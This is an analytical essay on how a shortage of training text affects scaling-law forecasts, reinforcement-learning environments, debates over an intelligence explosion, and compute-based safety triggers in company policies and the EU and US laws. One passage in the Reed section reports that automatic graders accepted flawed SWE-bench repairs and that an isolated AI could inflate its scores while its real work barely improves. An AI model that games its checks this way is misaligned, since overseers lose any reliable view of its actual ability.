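*Chinchilla Scaling* gives good reasons to distrust the published constants. It reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published constants fitted these runs badly. The original paper had rounded the constants, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. One of that paper's lead authors confirmed that the software had stopped early. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482,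 B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The table repeats the calculation with these and other constants. The last two columns give the compute equivalent of an infinitely large model, as a multiple of the starting compute.

| Constants | Best tokens per parameter | From that ratio | From 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 218 | 50 | 8 |
| Published, before rounding | 133 | 51 | 11 |
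| Refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* | 14 | 56 | 84 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 text | 20 | 51 | 52 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, FineWeb text | 0.07 | 152 | over a million |

The first three rows come from the same experiments, yet the gain from 20 tokens per parameter varies tenfold. Rounding alone changes it from 11 to 8. The last row is not believable at this scale, because extending the small-model fit by Lovelace and colleagues to 380 trillion tokens gives a best model with more than 5,000 trillion parameters.

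The agreement around 50 in the third column offers limited reassurance, because the result depends only on the exponents and four of the five fits have exponents between 0.28 and 0.37. Muennighoff and colleagues also forced their two exponents to be equal, which reduces the formula to 2^(2/α).

The losses are even less certain. With the refitted constants, the lowest possible loss is 1.827, well above the 1.752 at which the published calculation starts. Even an infinitely large model would then lower the loss by 0.010, and the researchers could read losses from the chart only to within about 0.01.

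### Extrapolating to a lopsided model

The calculation also uses the law where it is least reliable. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested the law on two large sets of training runs in *Skaling* (2026). It worked well in the middle of the range, but its errors reached several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. Undertraining creates this imbalance. A 5% error in a loss of 1.75 is about 0.09, more than the reducible loss at the start of the calculation.

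In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on how much text there is. Videau and colleagues found that it does. Growing both together lowered the loss more than the separate terms would predict, so they raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The formula for the value of an infinitely large model stays the same because k cancels out, but the fitted exponents change. On Meta's own runs, the value falls from about 54 times the starting compute under the Chinchilla law to about 6 times under the new one. On the other set, it falls from about 150 to about 90. The new law predicted held-out runs better on both sets. But on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, k was closer to 1 and the two laws were about equally accurate, so the figure of 6 may be specific to Meta's training setup.

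Even if the form of the law is settled, the runs may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits.

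This calculation starts at about 300,000 times the compute of the largest reconstructed Chinchilla run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened.

The factor of 50 also looks optimistic because the figure of 380 trillion tokens assumes that repeated text is equally useful to models of any size. If Lovelace and colleagues' simplest overfitting penalty is added to the Chinchilla loss formula with its published constants, the loss falls until the model is about five times its starting size, then rises. The developer could avoid the penalty by making a single pass over the 102 trillion unique tokens, but even an infinitely large model would then only reach a loss of 1.739, equivalent to about five times the starting compute. Stronger weight decay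 could improve on this.

### From loss to ability

A fall of 0.028 in the loss is small, but a difference of this order can accompany a clear difference in ability. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, and their predicted losses differ by only 0.057 under the published constants and 0.026 under the refitted ones. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a gap of more than seven percentage points between the two models on MMLU.

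Chinchilla's advantage came from extra text, so it doesn't show that undertraining would bring a similar improvement. Some of that text may have contained facts missing from Gopher's training data, and a larger model can't learn new facts from an unchanged stock of text.

A lower loss also does not always improve performance on tasks. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons at equal compute, the loss of a model with 950 million parameters was 0.055 lower than that of a model with 700 million. This difference is almost the same as the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the larger model did slightly worse on average across 19 language tasks.

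Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose the whole improvement of 0.028 came from one token in a hundred. The loss on those tokens would fall by 2.8, so the model would give the correct token 16 times its previous probability, for example 82% instead of 5%. The model would be far more capable if those tokens were the difficult steps in proofs or programs, but hardly anyone would notice the same improvement spread evenly over all tokens.

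Long tasks can magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. The scaling law doesn't predict either success rate, and nobody can calculate them from average loss on web pages.

The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lovelace and colleagues' fits give a minimum loss of 1.84 on FineWeb and 1.69 on the more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu. The difference may mean only that educational prose is easier to predict. A forecaster who cares about chemistry or computer security would need a scaling law for performance in those subjects, which can't be derived from the constants for general web text.

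The scaling law describes a model at the end of pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues use the inverse of the reducible loss as a rough measure of quality, and by that measure an infinitely large model would be 1.8 times as good as the starting model. The measure leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which can improve ability without changing this loss.

The calculation is therefore good evidence that once text runs out, further increases in pretraining compute would bring smaller and smaller gains, probably over several years. It can't show when capability will stop rising, because a model's abilities can keep improving after its pretraining loss has almost stopped falling.

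## Forecasting capability when progress no longer rests on public text

A shortage of text limits pretraining, but developers increasingly improve their models in later stages that need little of it. Analysts forecasting capability have to decide how much the shortage matters once those stages account for much of the improvement. Some forecasting models leave out data. In others, limited data caps the size of training runs, or slows progress without stopping it.

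### How forecasting models treat data

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Progress in his model depends on one quantity:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess is that the jump takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, and the median of his simulations is about three years. The formula doesn't include data, and he lists as a limitation that he models software and compute "but not data/environments". The omission is only partial, because past software progress came partly from better data.

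Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much effective compute investment buys and what share of work AI can do with it. The model "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs, particularly data availability, cost, and quality", and the paper warns that automation may therefore come later than predicted. Users can cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation, and a forecaster could use the same cap to simulate a shortage of text.

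Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the August 2024 report that added images and video to the stock, treats data as a cap. It estimates the largest training run that each input would allow, and the smallest of these limits decides the outcome:

largest run = min(limit from power, limit from chips, limit from data, …)

The data limit on training compute ranges from 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP. The power limit is about 2×10^29 FLOP, so data would be the tighter limit only near the bottom of its range.

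A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI assumed that compute would remain the limiting input. It expected enough data until 2030 "as long as either multimodal data or synthetic data proves tractable and worthwhile". The forecast depends heavily on that condition. To show how much text models can produce, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion a year, as much as a large published training set, but most of it was presumably ordinary answers to users.

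The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers continued growth in compute, algorithms and data technically feasible until around 2030, but calls the availability of training data after that unclear. It includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. In the scenario where progress slows, data supply is a bottleneck alongside hardware, infrastructure and energy. In the scenario where progress continues, data supply doesn't reach a substantial limit before 2030. The scenarios treat data as something that could slow progress, but they don't give a number for this effect that a forecaster could put into a model.

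The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company. The late 2025 version of its model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, suspected that data would be scarcer than that, which was one of his main reasons for adjusting the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 in his own forecast.

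The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group shortened its forecasts again, slightly, in its next update.

The choice of treatment greatly changes the forecast. Suppose that for three years after the exhaustion date, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress is 3-fold a year. Compute would then be 91 times as large. Under the published Chinchilla constants, using it to train larger models on the same text would give about as much improvement as a 17-fold increase in compute would if the amount of text could grow too.

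| Treatment of data | Growth in effective compute over three years |
|---|---|
| No constraint | about 2,500-fold |
| Drag: extra compute goes into larger models with the same text | about 470-fold |
| Drag, and software gains from better data also stop | about 55-fold |
| Cap: extra compute adds nothing, but software progress continues | 27-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 90, although both start from the same stock and the same exhaustion date. All four rows leave out the possibility that developers spend the extra compute on reinforcement learning.

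### How reinforcement learning turns compute into data

Reinforcement learning takes place in an environment, which is software in which a model can act and see the results. A coding environment might contain a program with a known fault, a terminal for running commands, and a description of what needs fixing. A checker scores the outcome, in this case by running tests on the repaired program.

Each time a model attempts a task, it produces a trajectory, a record of what it wrote, what it did and what happened. Because the model produces the trajectories, a developer can use computing power to generate training data.

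Tokens that a model generates by practicing in an environment take more compute to produce than text from the web, because both the model and the environment have to run, and sometimes a second model has to judge the result. In games, the rules provide both the environment and the way to check results, so practice is almost unlimited. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of play against itself, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer.

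Developers can still run short of useful tasks. If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, the checker's results provide no basis for favoring one trajectory over another in training. If a model tries each task 64 times with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt, only 6% of tasks will produce even one success. With a 1-in-100 chance, 47% will. Tasks that the model always solves are no longer useful, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones as their models improve.

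Expert demonstrations help models learn tasks that are too hard for them at first. A model that has seen a few worked examples may go from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. Demonstrations also record steps that people rarely publish. The web has plenty of finished spreadsheets but few records of an analyst building one, including the mistakes and corrections. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to provide such demonstrations by building financial models, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

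Epoch AI expects such specialist data to become more valuable, especially hard problems whose answers are easy to check. It also expects demand for knowledge that is scarce on the web, such as code in less common programming languages. If models get better at using search, developers will have less reason to buy facts that a model could look up.

The price of an environment depends on who has to build it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that makes coding environments, which describes one engineer spending a week to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Assuming that week costs $10,000, a billion dollars would buy 100,000 environments. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, so they could afford many environments at that price.

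People with the right expertise are harder to find. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that some of its work needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the number of top specialists is limited. Recordings of experts doing their normal jobs could be a substitute but are probably too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre warned that developers who go too fast will "just produce slop".

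### Why Forethought expects acceleration to survive

Forethought's September 2026 analysis asks whether a lack of data would prevent a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better training methods, which produce better AI researchers, and so on. Progress speeds up even though the supply of chips grows slowly. The analysis distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

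- Quantity: a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- Quality: it needs better examples of skills that the data already covers.
- Coverage: it needs examples of skills that the data lacks, such as operating factory machines.

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of training data to be a problem during an intelligence explosion. It thinks software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and that researchers looking for better methods can reuse the same text in every experiment.

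Developers now improve their data by filtering out weak text and paying experts, which brings the average closer to the best human work. Improving data quality will be harder once AI systems surpass the best humans, because they will have no better examples to copy. These systems could think about a problem for a long time, then train a successor to reach the same answer quickly. They could also set problems that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought thinks both methods would work but would take more effort than collecting what people already know.

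The coverage problem comes from new inventions. Today's models understand the transformer architecture because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the only material about it at first will be a handful of the system's own papers. Current models learn poorly from so few examples, and the system may therefore do worse research with its new method than with the old one. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers could address this problem by generating a large and varied body of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer.

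The argument for acceleration is that these handicaps apply about equally to every step. Losing human examples makes it harder to go from the first automated researchers to better ones, but it also makes the next improvement harder by about the same amount. So if each step would otherwise have been faster than the last, progress will still accelerate.

Suppose the first step would take 12 months without a data shortage, and each later step 70% as long as the one before.

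| Step | No shortage | Every step takes 50% longer | The handicap itself grows 1.5-fold each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| Third | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |

In the third column, which matches Forethought's argument, every step is slower but progress accelerates as before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

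Forethought is much less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers. It accepts that limited text already reduces the gains from pretraining, and that little data shows how researchers choose which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, companies may have to build environments for most parts of AI research. Forethought concludes that data limits could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

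For a forecast of the next few years, that concession matters more than the argument about acceleration. If automating AI research would take three years and the explosion one, doubling both would add three years before the explosion and only one during it. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a December 2025 essay, similarly argues that most of the path to transformative AI in *AI 2027* comes before the scenario has a superhuman coder, while research still moves at human speed.

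### Testing the two main assumptions

Forethought assumes that AI researchers will invent learning methods at least as data-efficient as humans. Its best evidence is that humans already learn this efficiently. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Models also learn faster from examples in a prompt than they do in training.

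Experimental evidence is more limited. The larger gains in data efficiency from regularization and ensembles were around 5- to 17-fold, but these were measured in small models and sometimes against weak baselines. Forethought itself is unsure how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved.

It argues that progress on computer tasks can carry over to real ones because learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method could learn both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control.

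These examples show that a method can work in several fields, but not that it will need little data in each. AlphaZero had exact rules and could generate as many training games as it needed by playing itself. Transformers usually need large datasets for images as well as text. Until somebody tries it, nobody will know whether a method that learns accounting software from ten examples would need thousands to learn how to run a chemical plant.

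Forethought expects companies to gather the necessary data quickly after an intelligence explosion. A thousand people in one occupation could record their work for four months and produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought thinks AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion. This depends on companies agreeing to share their data, which many now refuse to do. Forethought suggests paying them very well, or training a model that only the company supplying the data can use. An exclusive model would protect the company's secrets, but AI would learn more slowly because the developer couldn't pool data across an industry.

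The assumption of equal handicaps is also less secure than it looks. In the table's last column, the handicap still starts at only 50% but grows with each step, and progress never accelerates. If each step would otherwise take q times as long as the one before, acceleration stops when the handicap grows by a factor of 1/q per step. With q = 0.7, growth of 43% per step is enough to stop it.

The lack of relevant human text could plausibly become a growing handicap, because later inventions would build on earlier ones that no human has written about. Checking could also get harder, particularly for claims that need a large training run or a physical experiment to test.

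The handicap could also shrink. Once a training method can teach a new idea from a few papers, the lack of tutorials no longer matters, and Forethought expects this to happen during the explosion. This argument again depends on better data efficiency, which would need to arrive early for the handicap to fade. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect the handicap to stay constant.

Another problem is that some software improvements work better in larger training runs. Forethought estimates that if holding training compute constant would halve the pace of progress, this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. It classes this as a shortage of compute, since chips are by definition scarce during the explosion, but a shortage of text beforehand could deprive developers of the same gains. Forecasters should include that loss whether they attribute it to compute or to data.

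### The case that models need practice on real tasks

Reed thinks better learning methods can't solve the problem because much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Text about a task usually describes it or gives advice without recording the steps, so learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. For most other tasks, developers have no examples, so a method that needs a thousand times fewer of them doesn't help.

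Reed's best evidence is that AI companies pay engineers to fix failures one at a time. If reinforcement learning generalized well, a moderate number of environments would be enough, and developers could expect new skills to follow without further effort. Reed also says he has seen no convincing demonstration that this training produces broad improvement, more than a year after companies began to rely on it.

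The evidence is indirect. A company may pay for a thousand narrow environments because each brings a quick commercial gain, even if its models would eventually have learned the same skills without them. Companies also have good reason to keep successful generalization experiments secret.

Simulation wouldn't necessarily fill the gap, because a simulated task needs a checker too. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. An isolated AI system could therefore raise its scores for months while its work improved much less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

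Reed's most speculative argument is that some data doesn't exist until people react to a product. Customers may not know what they will buy until they see it, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't predict their choices. This is convincing for launching a business or negotiating a treaty, but much weaker for a subject such as chip design, where physics determines many of the answers and engineers already have good simulators.

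Forethought would reply that companies can collect the missing data. In Transformer, Reed considers an extreme version of that plan, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, explains their work aloud and answers the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that further attempts would add years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise expects models to need huge numbers of expert trajectories in every field.

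Self-driving cars are the clearest precedent for Reed's position. The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have compared them with AlphaZero, since both improve through repeated practice. AlphaZero needed hours, while the cars needed decades because safety and practical problems limited how quickly developers could test each version. But driving mistakes can kill people, and mistakes in most office work are less serious, so the comparison fits medicine or heavy industry better than bookkeeping.

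Reed has the stronger case on jobs that involve other people or physical equipment, but Forethought's position is better supported on AI research itself. An AI company already does the research it wants to automate, can record all of it, and can test many results by computer. However, judging which research direction will succeed may take months, so developers would get few examples of that skill, which is the most valuable one.

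### Why test scores don't settle the argument

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which models must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all the environments at launch, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

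A rise of at least 70 points in eight months is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. It is also evidence against the idea that models can improve quickly only on skills with many examples already on the web. But it doesn't show whether the improvement required a lot of new training data.

Between March and November, developers gained more compute and better training methods, and their models may have spent longer on each problem. Once the format was public, developers could also have built thousands of similar environments for training. Forethought's side could read the scores as a sign of better general learning, and Reed's as proof that companies can master any test with a clear score. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard one.

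*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same difficulty for automated AI research in general. People who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how the research works, so new results may not resolve their disagreement.

A controlled experiment could show whether a model's skills in a field come from general learning or from data specific to that field. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same compute, but remove every environment and demonstration related to the field from the second copy's training. If the second copy did nearly as well in the field, its skills there would have come from general learning, whereas a much worse result would mean that progress there depends on specific data. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether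 the gap shrinks as models improve. Leading companies have the data to do this, and the result would be far more useful to forecasters than another high score.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The first possibility, which has perhaps a one-in-four chance, is that scarce data stops being much of an obstacle. Reinforcement learning starts to generalize, models build most of their own environments, and new training methods learn from a few examples. Progress continues at its recent pace or accelerates, and by 2030 AI could resemble the human-level remote workers in the fastest OECD scenario. Rapid improvement on private tests in fields where developers have bought little data and built few environments would be the sign of this.

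Uneven progress is more likely, with a probability somewhat over 50%. In this scenario, models keep improving quickly in software, mathematics and other subjects where answers can be checked reliably, including much of AI research. In law, management and laboratory work, they improve mainly where developers obtain expert demonstrations or records from real use. Each field then needs its own capability forecast, with a later date where data is hard to collect. The gap between scores in checkable and uncheckable subjects would widen, and at the same time spending on specialist data would grow faster than spending on compute.

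In the remaining scenario, with perhaps a one-in-five chance, the shortage slows progress broadly. Larger pretraining runs improve models little, training in new environments adds only narrow skills, and automating AI research takes years longer than the AI Futures Project expects. By 2030 AI would be closer to the useful but limited assistants in the OECD's slower scenario. The evidence for this scenario would be two successive generations of models that barely improve on new private tests, even in coding, while training compute still grows 4- to 5-fold a year. If compute growth had also slowed, forecasters couldn't tell whether data or chips were the limit.

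## Triggers that count computing power, and what a data limit does to them

A trigger based on computing power works only while more compute reliably produces more capable models. A shortage of text weakens that link, and so does better data. The first company safety frameworks tried to allow for such changes by counting effective compute, but the laws that followed count raw operations.

### The first company triggers

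In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train the model without improvements in technique.

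The fourfold step came with a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning when a model was still sixfold short, in effective compute, of the level that worried the company. A model that only just avoids the warning will have four times the effective compute by the next round of tests. It will then still be 1.5-fold short of that level, so training can continue while the tests run. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress is 10-fold, effective compute grows 45-fold a year, and a 1.5-fold margin lasts less than six weeks.

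Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations after a smaller increase in compute. OpenAI would run them often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework did not define effective compute.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind required its early-warning tests to flag a model before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to repeat the tests after each sixfold increase. If the buffer were exactly sixfold, a model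 just outside it in one round of tests could reach the critical level just as the next round began.

Google DeepMind also defined the measure differently, as a single number that would use scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. As a rough guide, it equated a sixfold increase in the measure with a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This matches the Chinchilla rule, under which model and dataset grow in equal proportion, so each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.45. The guide fails once the dataset can't grow. Under the Chinchilla law's published constants, a developer who had already used all 380 trillion tokens in the running example would need a model about nine times larger to make the same gain.

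### How the wording changed

Anthropic revised its trigger first. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold step, lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. It had found that testing every three months led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

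By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute more exactly, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. It planned to measure this improvement during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It counted gains from fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no better measure of them.

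Anthropic dropped the fourfold step when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does the same within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

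Anthropic (2026) doesn't mention the fourfold step in the post announcing the rewrite. It says instead that capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. An exact rule for when to test is less useful if the tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

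Anthropic still uses the idea of effective compute in one of its capability thresholds, the one for AI that automates AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if AI plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count a steady or slowing pace as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

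A shortage of text could produce that case. Suppose it cut the yearly gain from compute from threefold to twofold, while AI tools raised the gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 4.5-fold. The total yearly gain would still be ninefold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating, which is fair as long as the shortage lasts. If developers then found a good substitute for human text, progress could speed up suddenly without any warning from the threshold.

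OpenAI dropped its twofold step in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. The change log lists twelve changes but not this one. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark elsewhere in the document that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. If so, a trigger based on training compute would miss a growing share of capability gains.

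Under its newer approach, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI based its decision on test results and expert assessments and did not use a compute count.

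Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. Version 2.0 of its framework, from 2025, refers to "alert thresholds", which flag a model for further assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, explains that version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels. These start an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level.

### Fixed lines in law

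Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

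California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish a report on each such model before release, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

None of these thresholds changes automatically. The European Commission can change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

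A developer can cross either threshold without running short of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6 trillion tokens and a run of 10^26 needs about 18 trillion, close to the size of the open dataset FineWeb. The largest training runs probably now use 1 to 2×10^27 FLOP, above both thresholds. A data limit therefore won't change whether the leading models count as high-risk under these laws. It does change how much a regulator can learn from how far a model exceeds a threshold, and it would matter more if lawmakers raised the thresholds to keep pace with the industry.

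### Counting compute spent on synthetic data

As human text gets scarcer, developers use more computing power to make data, and regulators have to decide whether to count that computing power in the total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, among the activities that count towards the 10^25 threshold. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers include the operations a model performs to generate training data, even data they later throw away. They can leave out the compute behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

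Including discarded data makes a large difference to the computing total. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites 10 trillion tokens of web pages at about their original length. At two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, that takes 3.2×10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the EU's threshold. If the developer instead wants 10 trillion tokens of checked solutions to hard problems and keeps one attempt in a hundred, writing all the attempts takes 1.6×10^25 FLOP, or 1.6 times the threshold, before the new model starts training.

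The rule tracks the computing power spent on producing training data more closely than how much that data improves the model, although the two sometimes agree. Checked solutions to hard problems take many attempts to produce, and they add new information. Rewriting existing text takes little computing power, but in Kang and colleagues' experiments, small models reached the same loss several times faster when rewrites made up a third of their training data. A developer that rewrites its text well can therefore get a more capable model with a lower total of computing power.

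The exemption for public data leaves another gap. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC includes 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens that anyone can download. A company that trains on them doesn't have to count the compute NVIDIA used to generate them, although its model benefits as much as if the company had generated them itself. The exemption is still practical, since a company often can't find out how much compute went into somebody else's dataset.

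California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. The compute a model uses for its attempts during reinforcement learning would probably count, but the compute a separate model uses to rewrite web pages before training starts may not. The same model could therefore have a higher total under EU rules than under California's. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, even if its own training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP.

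### When compute overstates ability

Repeated tokens count in full towards training compute. Forty passes over a dataset therefore take 40 times the compute of one pass, but under the effective-data formula they are equivalent to a single pass over only about 15 times as much unique text.

Training a model with 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. If those tokens came from forty passes over 460 billion unique ones, they would improve the model about as much as 7 trillion new tokens, which would take only 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train on. California would still classify the model as a frontier model, even though new data could have produced about the same result with less than half the compute at the state's threshold.

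Few developers would train this way on general web text, which is plentiful at that scale. It is more realistic for a model built on a small specialised collection. With four passes, which is common in practice, the overstatement is only 7% under the same formula. It could be much larger for frontier models if repetition helps them less, as several of the newer scaling laws imply.

A developer can also put extra compute into a larger model after the text runs out. The table shows how much more compute each fourfold step in effective compute would then take, starting from the compute-optimal model for 380 trillion tokens. It uses the published Chinchilla constants and assumes no software progress. With unlimited text, every step would require four times as much compute and take eleven months.

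| Step in effective compute | Extra compute needed | Time if compute grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| First fourfold step | 5-fold | 13 months |
| Second | a further 14-fold | 21 months |
| Third | no amount is enough | never |

The third step is out of reach because three fourfold steps multiply to 64, and even an infinitely large model trained on this text is equivalent to only about 50 times the starting compute. A trigger that counted raw operations would still require new tests every eleven months, so the developer would be testing models that had hardly changed, at least through pretraining.

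### When compute understates ability

Better data has the opposite effect, because a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. In the September 2026 experiment that compared old and new text collections, better text alone cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 1.51 a year. At that rate, effective compute rises fourfold in 3.4 years with no added compute. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for all software progress, the same rise takes about seven months.

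| What improves | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality alone, 1.51-fold a year | 20 months | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| All software, 3-fold a year | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| All software, 10-fold a year | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Compute alone, 4.5-fold a year | 6 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Compute 4.5-fold and software 10-fold | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |

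A trigger that counted only raw operations would never go off in the first three rows. At the pace in the last row, OpenAI's original rule would have required a full round of evaluations every two months, which suggests another reason companies may have given up fixed steps.

The same progress steadily lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model, while a threshold fixed in law stays where it is. Suppose a certain ability took 10^26 FLOP when California's law came into force. With software progress of 3-fold a year, a developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP after about two years. With 10-fold progress, that would take one year. If only data quality improved, it would take more than five and a half years.

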